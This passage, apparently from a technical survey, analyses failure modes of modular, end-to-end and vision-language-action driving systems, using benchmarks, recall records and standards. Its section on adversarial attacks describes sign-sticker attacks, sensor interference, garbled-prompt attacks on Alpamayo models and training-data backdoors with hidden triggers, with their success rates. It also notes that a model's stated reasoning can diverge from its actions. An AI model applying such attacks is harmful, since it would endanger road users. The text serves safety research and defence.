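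The stated reasoning can mislead people who use it as evidence of why the car acted as it did. After a near miss, an engineer might read that the model had mistaken a cyclist for a parked motorbike and add training examples of cyclists. If the trajectory never depended on that reasoning, the explanations may improve while the car repeats the mistake. A runtime monitor that compares the stated reasoning with the trajectory would detect contradictions, but it would miss cases where the two agree and are both wrong.

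Decoupling can cause harm more directly when different parts of a system use different outputs. If the text sets the turn signal and the action head sets the path, a car that outputs "left" but drives right would mislead other road users. A similar problem arises when a conventional planner takes its intended manoeuvre from the text but engineers have tested only the model's own trajectories.

Tighter coupling between the text and the path will also make the car brake more often for things that aren't there, such as the speed bumps that Alpamayo 1.5 described in the *VLADriveBench* tests. In the KAIST study, this model could drive without its explanation, but a wrong explanation still affected its driving, which is a safety concern. A consistency reward does not help here, because it rewards braking that matches a described speed bump whether or not the bump exists.

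## Adversarial attacks on each layer

An adversarial attack is a change to the scene, sensor signal, text input or training data intended to cause a failure. Like fog, an attack is a cause of failure rather than a failure mode. If a detector misses a pedestrian, the failure is in the perception layer, whether fog or a printed pattern caused it.

Engineers have to estimate the risk of deliberate attacks differently from the risk of accidental failures. Suppose a detector fails on one ordinary road sign in ten million. A fleet that passes a million signs a day then has one failure every ten days. If an attacker finds a pattern that causes the same failure and puts it on a sign that 500 of the cars pass each day, the fleet has 5,000 failures in ten days. The detector's error rate on ordinary signs hasn't changed, so years of accident-free driving are no evidence against this risk.

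Engineers therefore have to estimate how difficult an attack would be rather than how often it has happened. ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, uses factors such as the time, expertise and equipment that an attack requires. These estimates can go out of date quickly, because an attack takes much less skill to repeat once somebody has published it.

### What attackers change and what they know

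| What the attacker changes | Example | Access needed | Layer that usually fails first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | Stickers on a road sign | A public road | Perception |
| Sensor signal | Electromagnetic interference in a camera | Equipment near the car, or access to its data | Sensing |
| Text input | A garbled instruction to a VLA | The car's language interface or software | Reasoning or planning |
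| Training data | Recordings that teach a hidden response | The developer's data supply | Any layer that learns from the data |

Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. In a white-box attack, they have its weights and can compute which change to the input does the most damage. In a black-box attack, they lack the weights but may be able to send inputs and observe outputs. If they can't, they can develop the attack on a different model and hope that it transfers. NVIDIA has published the Alpamayo weights, so everyone has white-box access to those models, but an attack would still have to transfer to the smaller student model in a production car.

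An attack on the training data can go unnoticed in ordinary tests because the model drives normally until a trigger appears, such as a particular object at the roadside. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) warns that developers often fine-tune VLAs on demonstrations from unvetted sources. The survey mostly covers robot manipulation, so it is stronger evidence that VLAs are vulnerable than that driving models have been compromised.

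Research has concentrated on perception. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 53 papers on attacks and defences from 2017 to 2021. More than 86% targeted perception, and none targeted prediction or planning. These shares reflect what researchers chose to study, so they don't indicate which layers are safest. The review also covers attacks that aim to strand a car instead of crashing it, for example by making it detect a nonexistent obstacle or a permanent red light.

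### Road signs, from the laboratory to sold cars

The earliest paper in Shen and colleagues' review, from 2017, argued that adversarial attacks on object detection in self-driving cars were not a concern. In 2018, two papers demonstrated such attacks on camera detectors in the physical world, and altered stop signs became the standard test. Lidar can also be attacked, although it seemed a natural defence because a sticker changes a sign's colours but not its shape. In 2021, Cao and colleagues described objects whose altered shapes made both camera and lidar detection fail, and reported collisions in simulation.

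Most of the sign studies counted the video frames in which a detector missed the sign. A car can miss a sign in many frames and still stop, so Wang, Luo and colleagues tested the whole chain from detection to control in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023). They filmed stop signs with published attack patterns at distances of 4 to 45 metres and measured how often four detectors recognised them. They then fed these detection rates into a simulated car with a tracker, planner and controller.

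The attacks hid the sign in 5% to 71% of frames, depending on the attack and the detector. But the car never crossed the stop line at any of the three speeds tested, from 40 to 56 km/h, because the attacks were too weak at the distances where the car had to detect the sign to stop in time. At 48 km/h, the car needed about 15 metres to brake. One attack hid the sign in 53% of frames overall, but the detector still recognised it in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 metres away, so the tracker registered the sign in time.

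The simulation may have understated the attacks' strength because it dropped detections at random, frame by frame, whereas real misses can cluster. The result also depended on the attack design. An attack designed with the car's braking and tracking in mind raised the rate of stop-line violations by around 70%, presumably in percentage points, since the rate had started at zero.

Several of the same researchers then tested published attacks on four car models sold to the public by popular brands (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025). They reproduced three attacks that hide signs, developed each on two publicly available detectors, and drove the cars towards altered stop signs and speed-limit signs on the roof of a car park. The cars recognised the unaltered signs every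 time.

The altered sign had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign and attack. The success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers for attacks transferred to unfamiliar models. However, the two successful combinations, both against stop-sign recognition in the same car model, worked in all three runs. The laboratory results did not predict which attacks would work. One of the two successful attacks had a published transfer rate of 18.9%, while an attack with a rate of 89.8% failed on every car.

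Wang and colleagues suggest that memory may protect the cars. Three of the four models remembered a sign that the researchers had shown for a second and then hidden for a minute, until the car drove past its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could recognise it, whereas a fake sign has to fool the car only once. If there are n such moments and the attack succeeds at each with independent probability p, the chances are

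hiding a real sign: pⁿ

planting a fake sign: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.5 and n = 5, these are 3% and 97%. The low success rate for hiding attacks therefore doesn't show that the cars would resist fake signs, which the researchers did not test on them. Memory also doesn't explain the differences between these four models, because the only car the attacks fooled had memory, and the one without it resisted every attack.

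The test cars approached at 8 km/h, which gave them about 22 seconds to recognise a sign from 50 metres away. At 50 km/h they would have had less than 4 seconds, so hiding a sign may be easier at normal speed. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign to the driver, so the study did not demonstrate a crash or even a missed stop.

### Attacks on the trajectory

To make a modular car hit a pedestrian, an attacker typically has to corrupt the object list in a way that also misleads the planner. With an end-to-end network, the attacker can target the trajectory directly, without removing the pedestrian from an object list. *UniAda* (2026), for example, describes an attack on the steering and acceleration outputs of three end-to-end systems at the same time.

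Many recent end-to-end planners score a fixed set of candidate paths and choose the highest-scoring one. If a safe path scores 0.52 and a path into another car scores 0.50, a slight change to the image can reverse their order and make the planner choose the collision. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) attacked this choice in four planners on the NAVSIM benchmark with small changes to the front camera's images. The planned paths then led to at-fault collisions in 25.8% to 50.7% of scenes, depending on the planner.

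Two of the planners include a learned estimate of collision risk in their scores, but this didn't protect them because the estimate comes from the same altered image. The study gave the attacker full access to the model and the ability to change the camera feed, so the figures are closer to a worst case than a forecast. NAVSIM's short simulation doesn't let the car correct its course from new images, so the study shows that the planners produce dangerous plans, but not whether the car would crash during a drive.

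In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested Transfuser and Interfuser in closed-loop simulation on a single 1.1-kilometre route in CARLA. The attacker had no access to either model. The researchers simulated camera blur caused by sound waves, coloured stripes caused by electromagnetic interference, and digitally added ghost objects. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by 0.5 for each collision with a pedestrian, 0.6 for each with a vehicle, and other factors for lesser violations.

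Transfuser scored 100 without an attack and 0.13 when every camera frame was blurred. When only every eleventh frame was blurred, or about two a second, it scored 36, which corresponds to two collisions with vehicles, each of which multiplies the score by 0.6. Its other sensors, including lidar, worked normally. Interfuser, which has an additional safety controller, scored 70 with the same occasional blur but 1.5 with constant blur.

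A single route is not enough to rank the attacks. Without any attack, Interfuser drove so cautiously that it ran out of time and scored only 74, yet it scored 100 under some of the attacks. Transfuser's collapse under constant blur is much harder to attribute to chance.

### ReasonBreak and the Alpamayo models

VLAs also take text input, which an attacker might alter. *ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) tested Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 with prompts that kept their intended meaning but contained changes such as typos and odd capitalization. The images stayed the same, and the attack used only the models' outputs, not their weights.

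The open-loop test used 195 recorded samples. For each one, a program tried up to 100 garbled prompts and counted a success if any of them worked, so the results are upper bounds. If only one prompt in 50 worked, such a search would still succeed in 87% of samples (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). The closed-loop test used 50 clips in AlpaSim and garbled the prompt at random at every step, without searching for a more effective version.

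| Successful attacks (%) | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-loop: reasoning changed overall | 83.6 | 42.2 |
| Open-loop: trajectory error rose by more than 1 m | 33.6 | 11.5 |
| Closed-loop: reasoning changed, main text | 48–62 | 40–44 |
| Closed-loop: reasoning changed, appendix | 78–90 | 76–82 |
| Closed-loop: car strayed at least 0.5 m further | 72 | 48 |

The 89% attack success rate for reasoning in the paper's abstract is an open-loop result, although it appears with the 72% rate for trajectories in a sentence about closed-loop simulation. It covers only one part of the reasoning, the stated relation between the car and the object that matters. The closed-loop figures for reasoning are uncertain because the main text and the appendix are inconsistent.

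The closed-loop success rate for trajectories is higher than the open-loop rate, even though the attacker could not search. Small errors can build up as a car drives, but the closed-loop test also had a lower threshold for success. The car had to stray only half a metre further from the recorded path than in a clean run, for four steps in a row. With a threshold of three metres, the rate for Alpamayo 1 falls from 72% to 32%. Some of the successes may also be random variation, since two clean runs of the same clip can differ. Repeating the clean runs would show how often they meet the same criterion without an attack.

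Few of these successful attacks caused crashes. Alpamayo 1 had about three or four more collisions under attack across the 50 clips, which is still a system-level effect. The tests by Sahu and colleagues and the 2021 fusion attack also demonstrated system-level effects, in each case in simulation. The redesigned stop-sign attack caused traffic violations. In the open-loop samples, changing Alpamayo 1's reasoning did not increase its collision rate, which is consistent with the weak link between its reasoning and its trajectory.

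Because Alpamayo 1.5 shares an architecture with its predecessor, Nguyen and colleagues say the reinforcement learning NVIDIA added may have made it harder to attack. But the newer model also accepts navigation commands, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that training.

Teymoorianfard and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may also make successful attacks more dangerous. In the open-loop samples where the trajectory attack worked, the collision rate rose from 0% to 10.7% for Alpamayo 1.5, and from 9.8% to 15.6% for Alpamayo 1. But the attack on Alpamayo 1.5 worked in only about 22 samples, so its rise amounts to roughly two collisions. Averaged over all 195 samples, successful attacks raised the collision rate by 1.2 percentage points for Alpamayo 1.5 and 2.0 points for Alpamayo 1, so the newer model was safer overall in this test.

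The attacker's assumed access to the text is the least realistic part of the study. The study justifies it by citing errors in speech recognition and in-car dialogue. But according to *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026), Alpamayo 1's prompt consists of a role for the model and an instruction to produce reasoning followed by a trajectory. A passenger has no reason to speak this instruction, and a developer can store it in the software. An attacker who could change it at every step would probably have enough access to change the trajectory directly.

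Navigation commands are a more plausible target, because they change during a drive and may come from outside the driving model. Garbling them changed Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory in 12.4% of open-loop samples, again after a search. Cars that take free-form requests from passengers could be more vulnerable. Lengthening Alpamayo 1's prompt from 12 to 51 tokens raised the attack's open-loop success rate for trajectories from 15% to 53%. Clearly written malicious instructions had little effect on either model.

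### Defences

A simple defense against garbled prompts is a filter that removes stray symbols and replaces misspelled words with the closest match from a short list. In the open-loop test, the filter lowered the success rate for changing Alpamayo 1's overall reasoning from 83.6% to 42.8%. A prompt stored as a constant and protected from changes would not need the filter. Passengers' requests would need it more, but they use too many different words for a short list.

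Software can also be used to detect attacks. Sahu and colleagues trained a small network to compare overlapping camera views and successive frames, and it classified all 4,450 test samples correctly. However, the test used the same three kinds of attack as the training, and the attacker did not know about the detector. They also did not test how the car should respond to an alarm. Stopping may be safe on a quiet street, but it would let an attacker strand the car by triggering the detector.

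Another defence is to include attacks in the training data. *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024) notes that methods designed for a single module don't carry over easily to end-to-end models, because making one part of a network more resistant may not improve the final trajectory. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) searches for scenes that defeat a particular planner and pairs each with a safe way out. It targets planning because, in the large majority of collisions it analysed, the planners had detected the threat but failed to respond.

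Training on 50 such scenes roughly halved the closed-loop collision rate of each of two planners and largely preserved their normal driving. DiffusionDrive improved only about a third as much when trained on scenes designed to defeat the other planner, so developers may have to repeat the search whenever they change the model.

A separate check of the chosen path could protect against attacks that the developers did not anticipate. The planners in *Off the Rails* had no such check. The check needs data that the attacker hasn't altered, such as lidar distances when the attack targets the camera. It also has to tolerate normal traffic, or the car will keep stopping unnecessarily, as Interfuser did on its drive without an attack.

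## Does the dominant failure change with the architecture?

Some safety research pairs each architecture with a problem of its own, as Wang and colleagues do in the abstract of their survey. A stronger claim is that the dominant failure changes when developers change the architecture. As an argument, it has four steps:

1. Modular systems fail mostly because perception is wrong or because information gets lost between modules.
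2. Training the whole system as one network removes the handovers between modules, but the network can learn misleading cues, so causal confusion becomes the main problem.
3. Adding a language model adds reasoning, so false reasons, and reasons that the car doesn't follow, become the main problem.
4. The dominant failure therefore changes with the architecture.

Researchers have found that newer architectures fail in new ways. Some networks stay stopped because they are already stopped (the inertia problem), and one VLA described speed bumps on a street that had none. But a new kind of failure becomes dominant only if it outweighs the old ones that remain. Joint training removes the messages between modules, but it doesn't remove fog or make a half-hidden pedestrian easier to detect. Whether the dominant failure changes with the architecture therefore depends on how many failures of each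 kind occur and on what "dominant" means.

### Most frequent, most harmful or hardest to detect

Suppose that over a million kilometres a VLA brakes needlessly 200 times, gives a false reason for a correct manoeuvre 50 times and fails to detect a pedestrian in its path twice. Needless braking is the most frequent failure, and missed pedestrians are probably the most harmful. False reasons are the hardest to detect, because the drive looks normal. A new architecture could change one of these rankings without changing the other two.

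Frequency is also misleading when stated as a share of all failures. If perception fails 60 times per million kilometres and planning fails 30 times, perception dominates. If a better detector then cuts perception failures to 20, planning becomes the dominant failure, although the planner has not changed.

### Disengagements and software bugs

California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report disengagements, in which control passes from the software to the human test driver. Banerjee, Jha and colleagues analysed 5,328 disengagements from September 2014 to November 2016 (*Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, 2018). They used a program to match phrases in the companies' descriptions to a list of causes, and attributed about 44% of the disengagements to perception, 20% to planning and control, and 34% to computer hardware and software.

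These shares seem to support the idea that modular systems fail mostly through perception, but they rest on less data than the total suggests. The paper breaks down the causes for only five companies, and almost all of Tesla's reports were too vague to classify. The other four (Delphi, Nissan, Volkswagen and Waymo) filed 1,431 reports, about 27% of the total. Weighting their figures by report count gives 43%, 22% and 33%, so the headline shares probably describe these four companies.

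Perception's share of disengagements also varied by company. It was about half at Delphi, Nissan and Waymo, but only 3% at Volkswagen, where the computing system caused 83%. Although Delphi and Waymo had similar shares, perception caused about 145 disengagements per 10,000 miles at Delphi and about 2 at Waymo, based on their mileage.

The causes rank differently in later counts. Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024) sorted the California reports from 2022 and 2023 in *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, written for the US Department of Transportation. They also summarised an earlier study of reports from 2014 to 2018.

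| Reporting period | Reports analysed | Largest cause | Share due to perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2016 (Banerjee and colleagues) | 5,328 | Perception, 44% | 44% |
| 2014–2018 | 5,731 | Planning, 35% | 21% |
| 2022 | 8,216 | Planning, 30% | 21% |
| 2023 | 6,562 | Prediction, 30% | 12% |

The two oldest studies draw on overlapping reports but identify different leading causes, partly because Banerjee and colleagues count weather, construction zones and emergency vehicles as perception problems, while the study of 2014 to 2018 puts such conditions in a separate category with 12% of cases. The 2014 to 2018 study also excluded about 147,000 reports from two companies because their descriptions hardly varied.

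The change between 2022 and 2023 partly reflects which companies were testing. Apple filed 73% of the reports in 2022 and 49% in 2023. Bosch, which filed none in 2022, supplied 45% of the distinct descriptions in 2023, most of them about control. Khan and colleagues warn that their categories generally describe functional insufficiencies rather than root causes.

Disengagements are also a poor guide to harm. Human drivers initiated 86% of the disengagements in 2022 and 2023, sometimes only as a precaution, and companies used their own definitions of what to report. In the older data, Banerjee and colleagues counted 42 accidents, one for every 127 disengagements. They note that the manufacturers had not disclosed their architectures. Most of the cars were probably modular, given the period, but nobody can confidently sort these records by architecture.

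Open-source software avoids that problem because anyone can read its design. Garcia, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs*, examined 499 bugs that developers had fixed by mid-2019 in Apollo and Autoware, which were both modular.

| Component | Bugs in Apollo | Bugs in Autoware |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 93 | 42 |
| Perception | 30 | 53 |
| Localisation (the car's own position) | 10 | 47 |
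| Prediction | 7 | 1 |
| Control | 4 | 0 |

Planning had the most bugs overall, with 135 compared with 83 in perception, but only because of Apollo. In Autoware, perception and localisation each had more bugs than planning. The component with the most bugs therefore differed between two systems with the same basic architecture.

Only 11 of the 499 bugs came from misuse of a software interface, such as calling another component's functions in the wrong order. This is weak evidence against the idea that modular systems fail between modules, because information can be lost without any misuse. For example, a detector can pass on a heading without its uncertainty even when every function call is correct. In a larger follow-up, *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Huai and colleagues (2025) examined 1,331 bug fixes in the same two systems. They list path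 planning, data flow and configuration among the dominant repair patterns, and link corrections of data flow to 364 of 2,473 recorded symptoms. Errors in how data move through the software are evidently common, but the count doesn't show how many crossed from one module to another.

Bug counts also leave out most learned weaknesses, because a detector can miss people in dark coats even when its code has no errors. Garcia and colleagues found that 28% of the bugs affected driving, and developers had explicitly described only 5 of the 499 as safety or security problems.

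A driving system that relies heavily on a learned model can still have many ordinary bugs in the software around that model. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes a study of 235 bugs in Openpilot, one such system. Of these, 31% concerned the connection to particular car models and 26% concerned planning or control.

The modular step of the argument is therefore much weaker than it sounds. Perception failures were the most common in one early count, but planning or prediction failures were the most common in later ones. The California reports also end in 2023 and Garcia's bug records in 2019, so they can't provide a current failure rate for any modular system.

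### What planners get wrong in simulation

In simulation, researchers can count every failure of a known planner on a fixed set of routes. *TrajWAM* (2026) presents a vision-language driving model with about 4 billion parameters and reports its results on 220 official routes, the number in Bench2Drive. The model failed on 54. It left the planned route in 21 of these failures, hit a vehicle in 13 and ran out of time in 12, with some overlap. In 24 of the 54, the car reached its destination but broke a rule on the way. These cases included eight vehicle collisions and one red-light violation.

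These are the failures one would expect from any driving system. The list has no category for false reasoning, so a false belief may have led to some of the 21 deviations. But the list does show that a model with a language component still makes many ordinary driving mistakes.

A finer breakdown in *CoSel* (2026) shows how little we can learn about the causes of collisions from their number. An end-to-end planner had 44 collisions with other road users on the V2Xverse-85 benchmark. In 17 of them, the other road user was behind the car at impact, and in 8 more the car was almost stationary. The benchmark includes a pedestrian who runs along the lane behind the car at 3 m/s and reaches any car that slows down. In the remaining 19 collisions, the moving car drove into someone who wasn't behind it.

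The same planner got stuck on 36 routes. On 25 of them, a stationary or slow road user was in front of the car during the last ten seconds, so the car had a reason to wait. The inertia problem is a more plausible explanation for the other 11, but nobody tested for it there.

Counts can also include one mistake several times. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) ran TF++, an end-to-end network, in two simulated towns and found that collisions were by far the most frequent infraction. It treats timeouts, blocked cars and driving off the road as mostly consequences of collisions. TF++ had 0.03 pedestrian collisions per kilometre in one town and 0.20 in the other, so a ranking of failures could differ considerably between towns.

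The results differ on NAVSIM, which scores short planned paths. *DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) focuses on plans that score zero. A plan scores zero if it hits a moving road user, leaves the drivable area or departs seriously from the intended direction. On 12,146 test samples, the end-to-end planner DiffusionDrive produced 653 such plans, or 5.4%, and 448 of them left the drivable area.

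Its most frequent severe failure was thus at the road edge. But the same is true of almost every planner in the comparison, including one that only continues at constant velocity. The table gives the points lost out of 100 on the two measures.

| Planner | Collisions | Leaving the drivable area |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 32.0 | 42.2 |
| Network given only the car's own motion | 7.0 | 22.7 |
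| UniAD | 2.2 | 8.1 |
| DiffusionDrive | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| DriveSafer | 1.7 | 1.3 |

If failure types rank in the same order for a planner that ignores the road and a planner with cameras and lidar, the ranking probably reflects the test scenes as much as the planners.

DriveSafer reversed the order of failure types without replacing the underlying network. It penalises unsafe plans during training, and while driving it compares several slightly different paths with a map and forecasts of other road users. Zero-score plans fell from 653 to 340, including a drop from 448 to 154 in those that left the drivable area. The remaining zero-score plans, calculated by subtraction, fell only from 205 to 186.

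Sural and Rajkumar write that simple rule-based planners easily avoid many of these failures. Their comparison doesn't include a modular planner, but the result makes their claim plausible for road edges, because a planner that checks a map should seldom leave the road. This is some of the better evidence that dominant failures can change with design. But the important difference is access to a map and a rule for using it, and developers can give both to an end-to-end system.

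NAVSIM is also poor at revealing failures to respond to traffic. *Driving on Memory* compared DrivoR, a planner that observes the current scene, with MemoryDrivoR, which relies on stored memory. On Bench2Drive, MemoryDrivoR hit more pedestrians, had more collisions when another car cut in or braked hard, and ran more red lights. On NAVSIM, DrivoR had no clear advantage in any type of interaction.

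None of these breakdowns shows that causal confusion is the leading cause. To establish that, researchers would have to test every failure in a benchmark by changing the suspected cue and keeping the rest of the scene the same. In most of the collisions that *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes* analysed, the planner had detected the threat but failed to respond. Either causal confusion or too little training on emergencies could explain this.

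A fair test would run all three architectures through the same scenes with the same sensors and maps. Kapse notes a lack of comprehensive studies that directly compare modular and end-to-end systems. The 2017 paper that introduced the CARLA simulator compared a modular pipeline and learned networks on the same routes, and the modular and imitation-trained systems performed similarly in most conditions. Those systems are far older than current planners, and none used language.

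### Waymo recalls and Tesla investigations

US road records have an advantage over any benchmark because they cover real cars and real injuries. But they rarely show which layer failed, because regulators usually publish what the car did and only sometimes why.

| Record | Evidence about the layer | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo recall, February 2024: two cars hit the same towed pickup | Prediction | Whether a more cautious planner would have avoided it |
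| Waymo recall, June 2024: a car hit a utility pole | Map, perception and planning together | Which single repair would have been enough |
| Waymo recall, May 2025: cars hit gates and chains | Behaviour only | Whether the cars missed the barriers or misjudged them |
| Waymo recall, December 2025: cars passed stopped school buses | Mostly behaviour | Whether the cars missed the bus's signals or handled them wrongly |
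| Tesla investigation, opened October 2024: crashes in glare, fog and dust | Sensing or perception | How far planning contributed |
| Tesla investigation, opened October 2025: traffic violations | Behaviour only | Whether the network missed signals or failed to obey them |

Waymo attributed the pickup collisions to its software wrongly predicting the pickup's path. A tow truck was pulling the pickup at an odd angle, so it wasn't moving in the direction it faced. Waymo could give this unusually specific explanation because its software produced a forecast that engineers could inspect.

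According to Waymo's recall report, the utility pole crash required several conditions to coincide. The map showed no hard road edge between the pole and the road, the perception software gave the pole a low score for potential damage, and the pole stood in the car's intended path. An engineer could therefore classify the crash as a failure of the mapping, perception or planning layer.

The school-bus cases show how a record of a failure can leave it unclear which layer failed. In Atlanta in September 2025, a Waymo car stopped beside a school bus and then drove around the front of it while children were getting off. The manoeuvre suggests that the car had detected the bus as an obstacle. Waymo said that the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's position, which would make the failure a sensing problem. But the school district in Austin, Texas, reported at least 19 cases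 of Waymo cars passing its stopped buses, some of them after a software update, and one blocked view can't explain them all. Waymo's December recall covered 3,067 vehicles.

These recalls also can't be treated as a sample of modular failures. Waymo described its system in late 2025 as a hybrid whose parts exchange learned features, and the design may have been different when each crash happened.

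Tesla offers something closer to a before-and-after comparison, because it announced in early 2024 that one network had replaced its hand-written code for city streets. In February 2023, it recalled about 363,000 cars because Full Self-Driving could go straight on from a turn-only lane or enter a junction with a stop sign without fully stopping. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.9 million cars based on 58 reports. The reports included cars running red lights, entering the wrong side of the road and, again, going straight on from a turn-only lane.

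The same kinds of dangerous behaviour appear under both designs, but they may have different causes. The old software might have applied a badly written rule, while the new network might have learned from drivers who roll through stop signs. The two records cover different fleets, and neither gives a failure rate per kilometre for the old or the new software.

The visibility investigation bears more directly on perception. NHTSA opened it after four crashes between November 2023 and May 2024, one of which killed a pedestrian. Tesla introduced the end-to-end version during those months. When NHTSA upgraded the investigation in March 2026, it wrote that in the crashes it had reviewed, the system did not recognise that the cameras' view was impaired until immediately before the crash, and that it had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. This is a familiar perception failure in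 a system that Tesla describes as end-to-end, although the investigation is still open and its findings are not final.

These cases are not a sound basis for deciding which company's design is safer. Waymo's cars drive with no one at the wheel in selected areas that the company has mapped. Tesla's Full Self-Driving runs on customers' cars across the country, with a driver who is supposed to intervene. If the driver brakes in time, there is no crash to record, so Tesla's crash record contains mainly failures that the driver didn't catch. The two companies' cars also encounter different roads and weather. The differences in supervision and driving conditions both affect which failures appear most often.

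### Three robot policies with different failure patterns

Evidence from outside driving suggests that how a network produces its output can affect how it fails. Krishnam Gupta (2026), in *How VLAs Fail Differently*, ran 450 simulated episodes with three robot-manipulation policies and recorded their commands. Two of the policies, VQ-BeT and Diffusion Policy, each pushed an object to a target in 200 episodes under identical conditions. VQ-BeT chooses from a fixed set of learned movements, while Diffusion Policy starts from random noise and refines it into a smooth path.

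The two policies succeeded about equally often, in 56.5% and 58% of episodes, but moved very differently. VQ-BeT's jerk (how abruptly its acceleration changed) was 2.7 times as high as Diffusion Policy's, but it stalled for only one step in total, compared with 117 for Diffusion Policy.

Gupta then tested which signals could distinguish failed episodes from successful ones. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a failed episode scores higher on a signal than a successful one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

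| Signal | VQ-BeT | Diffusion Policy | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent changes of direction | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Jerk | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Speed violations | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

Jerk was a good warning of failure for VQ-BeT but no use for Diffusion Policy. Frequent changes of direction were a useful warning for all three architectures. The study therefore gives evidence of a difference between architectures and of a failure pattern they share.

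The third policy, ACT, moved a two-armed robot with 14 joints in a different task, so its results mix the effects of architecture and task, as Gupta acknowledges. VQ-BeT and Diffusion Policy also differ in size by a factor of seven, and the study tested one trained version of each. Although the title calls the policies VLAs, none takes language instructions in its standard form. The study compares ways of generating movements, so it doesn't test whether adding language changes the dominant failure. The result suggests that two driving planners with the same collision rate may need different warning signals.

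### One missed cyclist under three names

Suppose a modular car, an end-to-end car and a VLA all fail to detect the same cyclist at dusk and hit her. The modular system's log has no entry for her, so the engineer records a missed object. The end-to-end network has no object list, so a second engineer records an unsafe path and may suspect causal confusion. The VLA's output was "the road is clear", so a third engineer records a hallucination. In a table of these crashes, the dominant failure would appear to change with the architecture, although all three cars failed to detect the cyclist.

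Real studies are open to this bias. Banerjee and colleagues describe a crash in which a Waymo prototype was giving way to a pedestrian, the test driver took over, and a car hit the prototype from behind. They report that the cause was logged as a reckless road user or an incorrect prediction of behaviour, but they attribute the crash to perception, which had not interpreted the developing scene in time. The same crash could therefore be counted under road-user behaviour, prediction or perception.

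A failure is easier to label as a "false belief" when the model gives its reasons in text. In *DrivingBench* (2026), general vision-language models drove a real Toyota Corolla around a course marked with cones, and 8 of 11 attempts failed at the first turn. The researchers required a short reason with every command and found that this made the failures much easier to categorise. An end-to-end network gives no such reasons, so the same failure would be hard to label as a false belief. Stated reasons are useful for learning what a model claimed to believe, but they do not always determine what it does.

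The choice of what to count has a similar effect. *CorrectAD* (2025) defines a failure of an end-to-end planner as a planned path that leads to a collision. Experts describe the causes of some of these failures, the method groups the descriptions, and a language model summarises what each group has in common. A car that never sets off at a green light hits nothing, so the inertia problem would be missing from the resulting list even if it were common.

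Hybrid systems make the labels even less certain. DriveSafer adds a map check and a forecast of other road users to an end-to-end planner. If the forecast is wrong and the car hits someone, the failure looks like one from a modular system, but a benchmark would list it under end-to-end planning.

### Old failures remain and new ones join them

Changing the architecture may mostly add new failures to the existing ones. Every architecture can still miss objects, misjudge how people will move and choose bad paths. End-to-end training adds new opportunities for causal confusion, and a language model can also give false reasons or produce reasoning that the trajectory doesn't follow.

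The evidence favours the view that newer architectures add failure modes while the older ones persist. The vision-language model in *TrajWAM* still hits vehicles and leaves its route. Tesla's record includes failures to detect vehicles and follow lane rules after the move to a single network. The experiments on hallucination and reasoning-action decoupling show that VLAs can fail in additional ways, but none shows that the older failures became rare.

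Changing the architecture removes some failures as well as adding others. After the Cruise collision, one part of the software passed a wrong position to another, which chose the wrong response. A network without that handover can't fail in exactly this way, though it may form the same false estimate internally. A VLA can also reintroduce a handover, between its text and its action head.

The records don't establish whether the most frequent failure depends on architecture. The leading cause changed between years within the California reports and differed between two modular systems with the same basic design. That is as much variation as we would expect between architectures if architecture did matter. The road records also don't show that the most harmful failure changes with architecture. Hitting a person or vehicle that the car missed or misjudged remains a leading candidate for the most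 harmful failure in every design.

The claim is strongest for the failure that is hardest to detect. In a modular system, this may be a detail lost because the interface had no field for it, since each logged message still looks correct. In an end-to-end network, it may be reliance on the wrong cue, which still produces good results on ordinary recordings. In a VLA, it may be a plausible sentence that played no part in the decision. These differences follow from what engineers can inspect in each design, so they don't depend on the missing failure rates.

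## Failure classes in hazard analysis

Engineers carry out a hazard analysis before a car drives on public roads, because they can't wait for a fleet to show which failure is dominant. They list the ways the car could hurt someone, judge how serious each one is and decide what to do about it. Failure classes such as "missed object" and "causal confusion" give them a checklist. Four documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) describe most of this work for cars, and the kind of failure determines which one applies.

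### Which ISO document applies

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. Under ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018), the analyst first defines the system and then looks for situations in which a malfunction would be dangerous. The analyst classifies each combination of malfunction and situation, such as failing to brake in city traffic, by severity, exposure (how often the car is in that situation) and controllability (how easily the people involved can still avoid harm). These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, where D brings the strictest requirements. Finally, the analyst writes a safety goal, such as "the car must brake for people in its path". In a car without a driver, only other road users can still avoid the harm, so controllability is usually poor.

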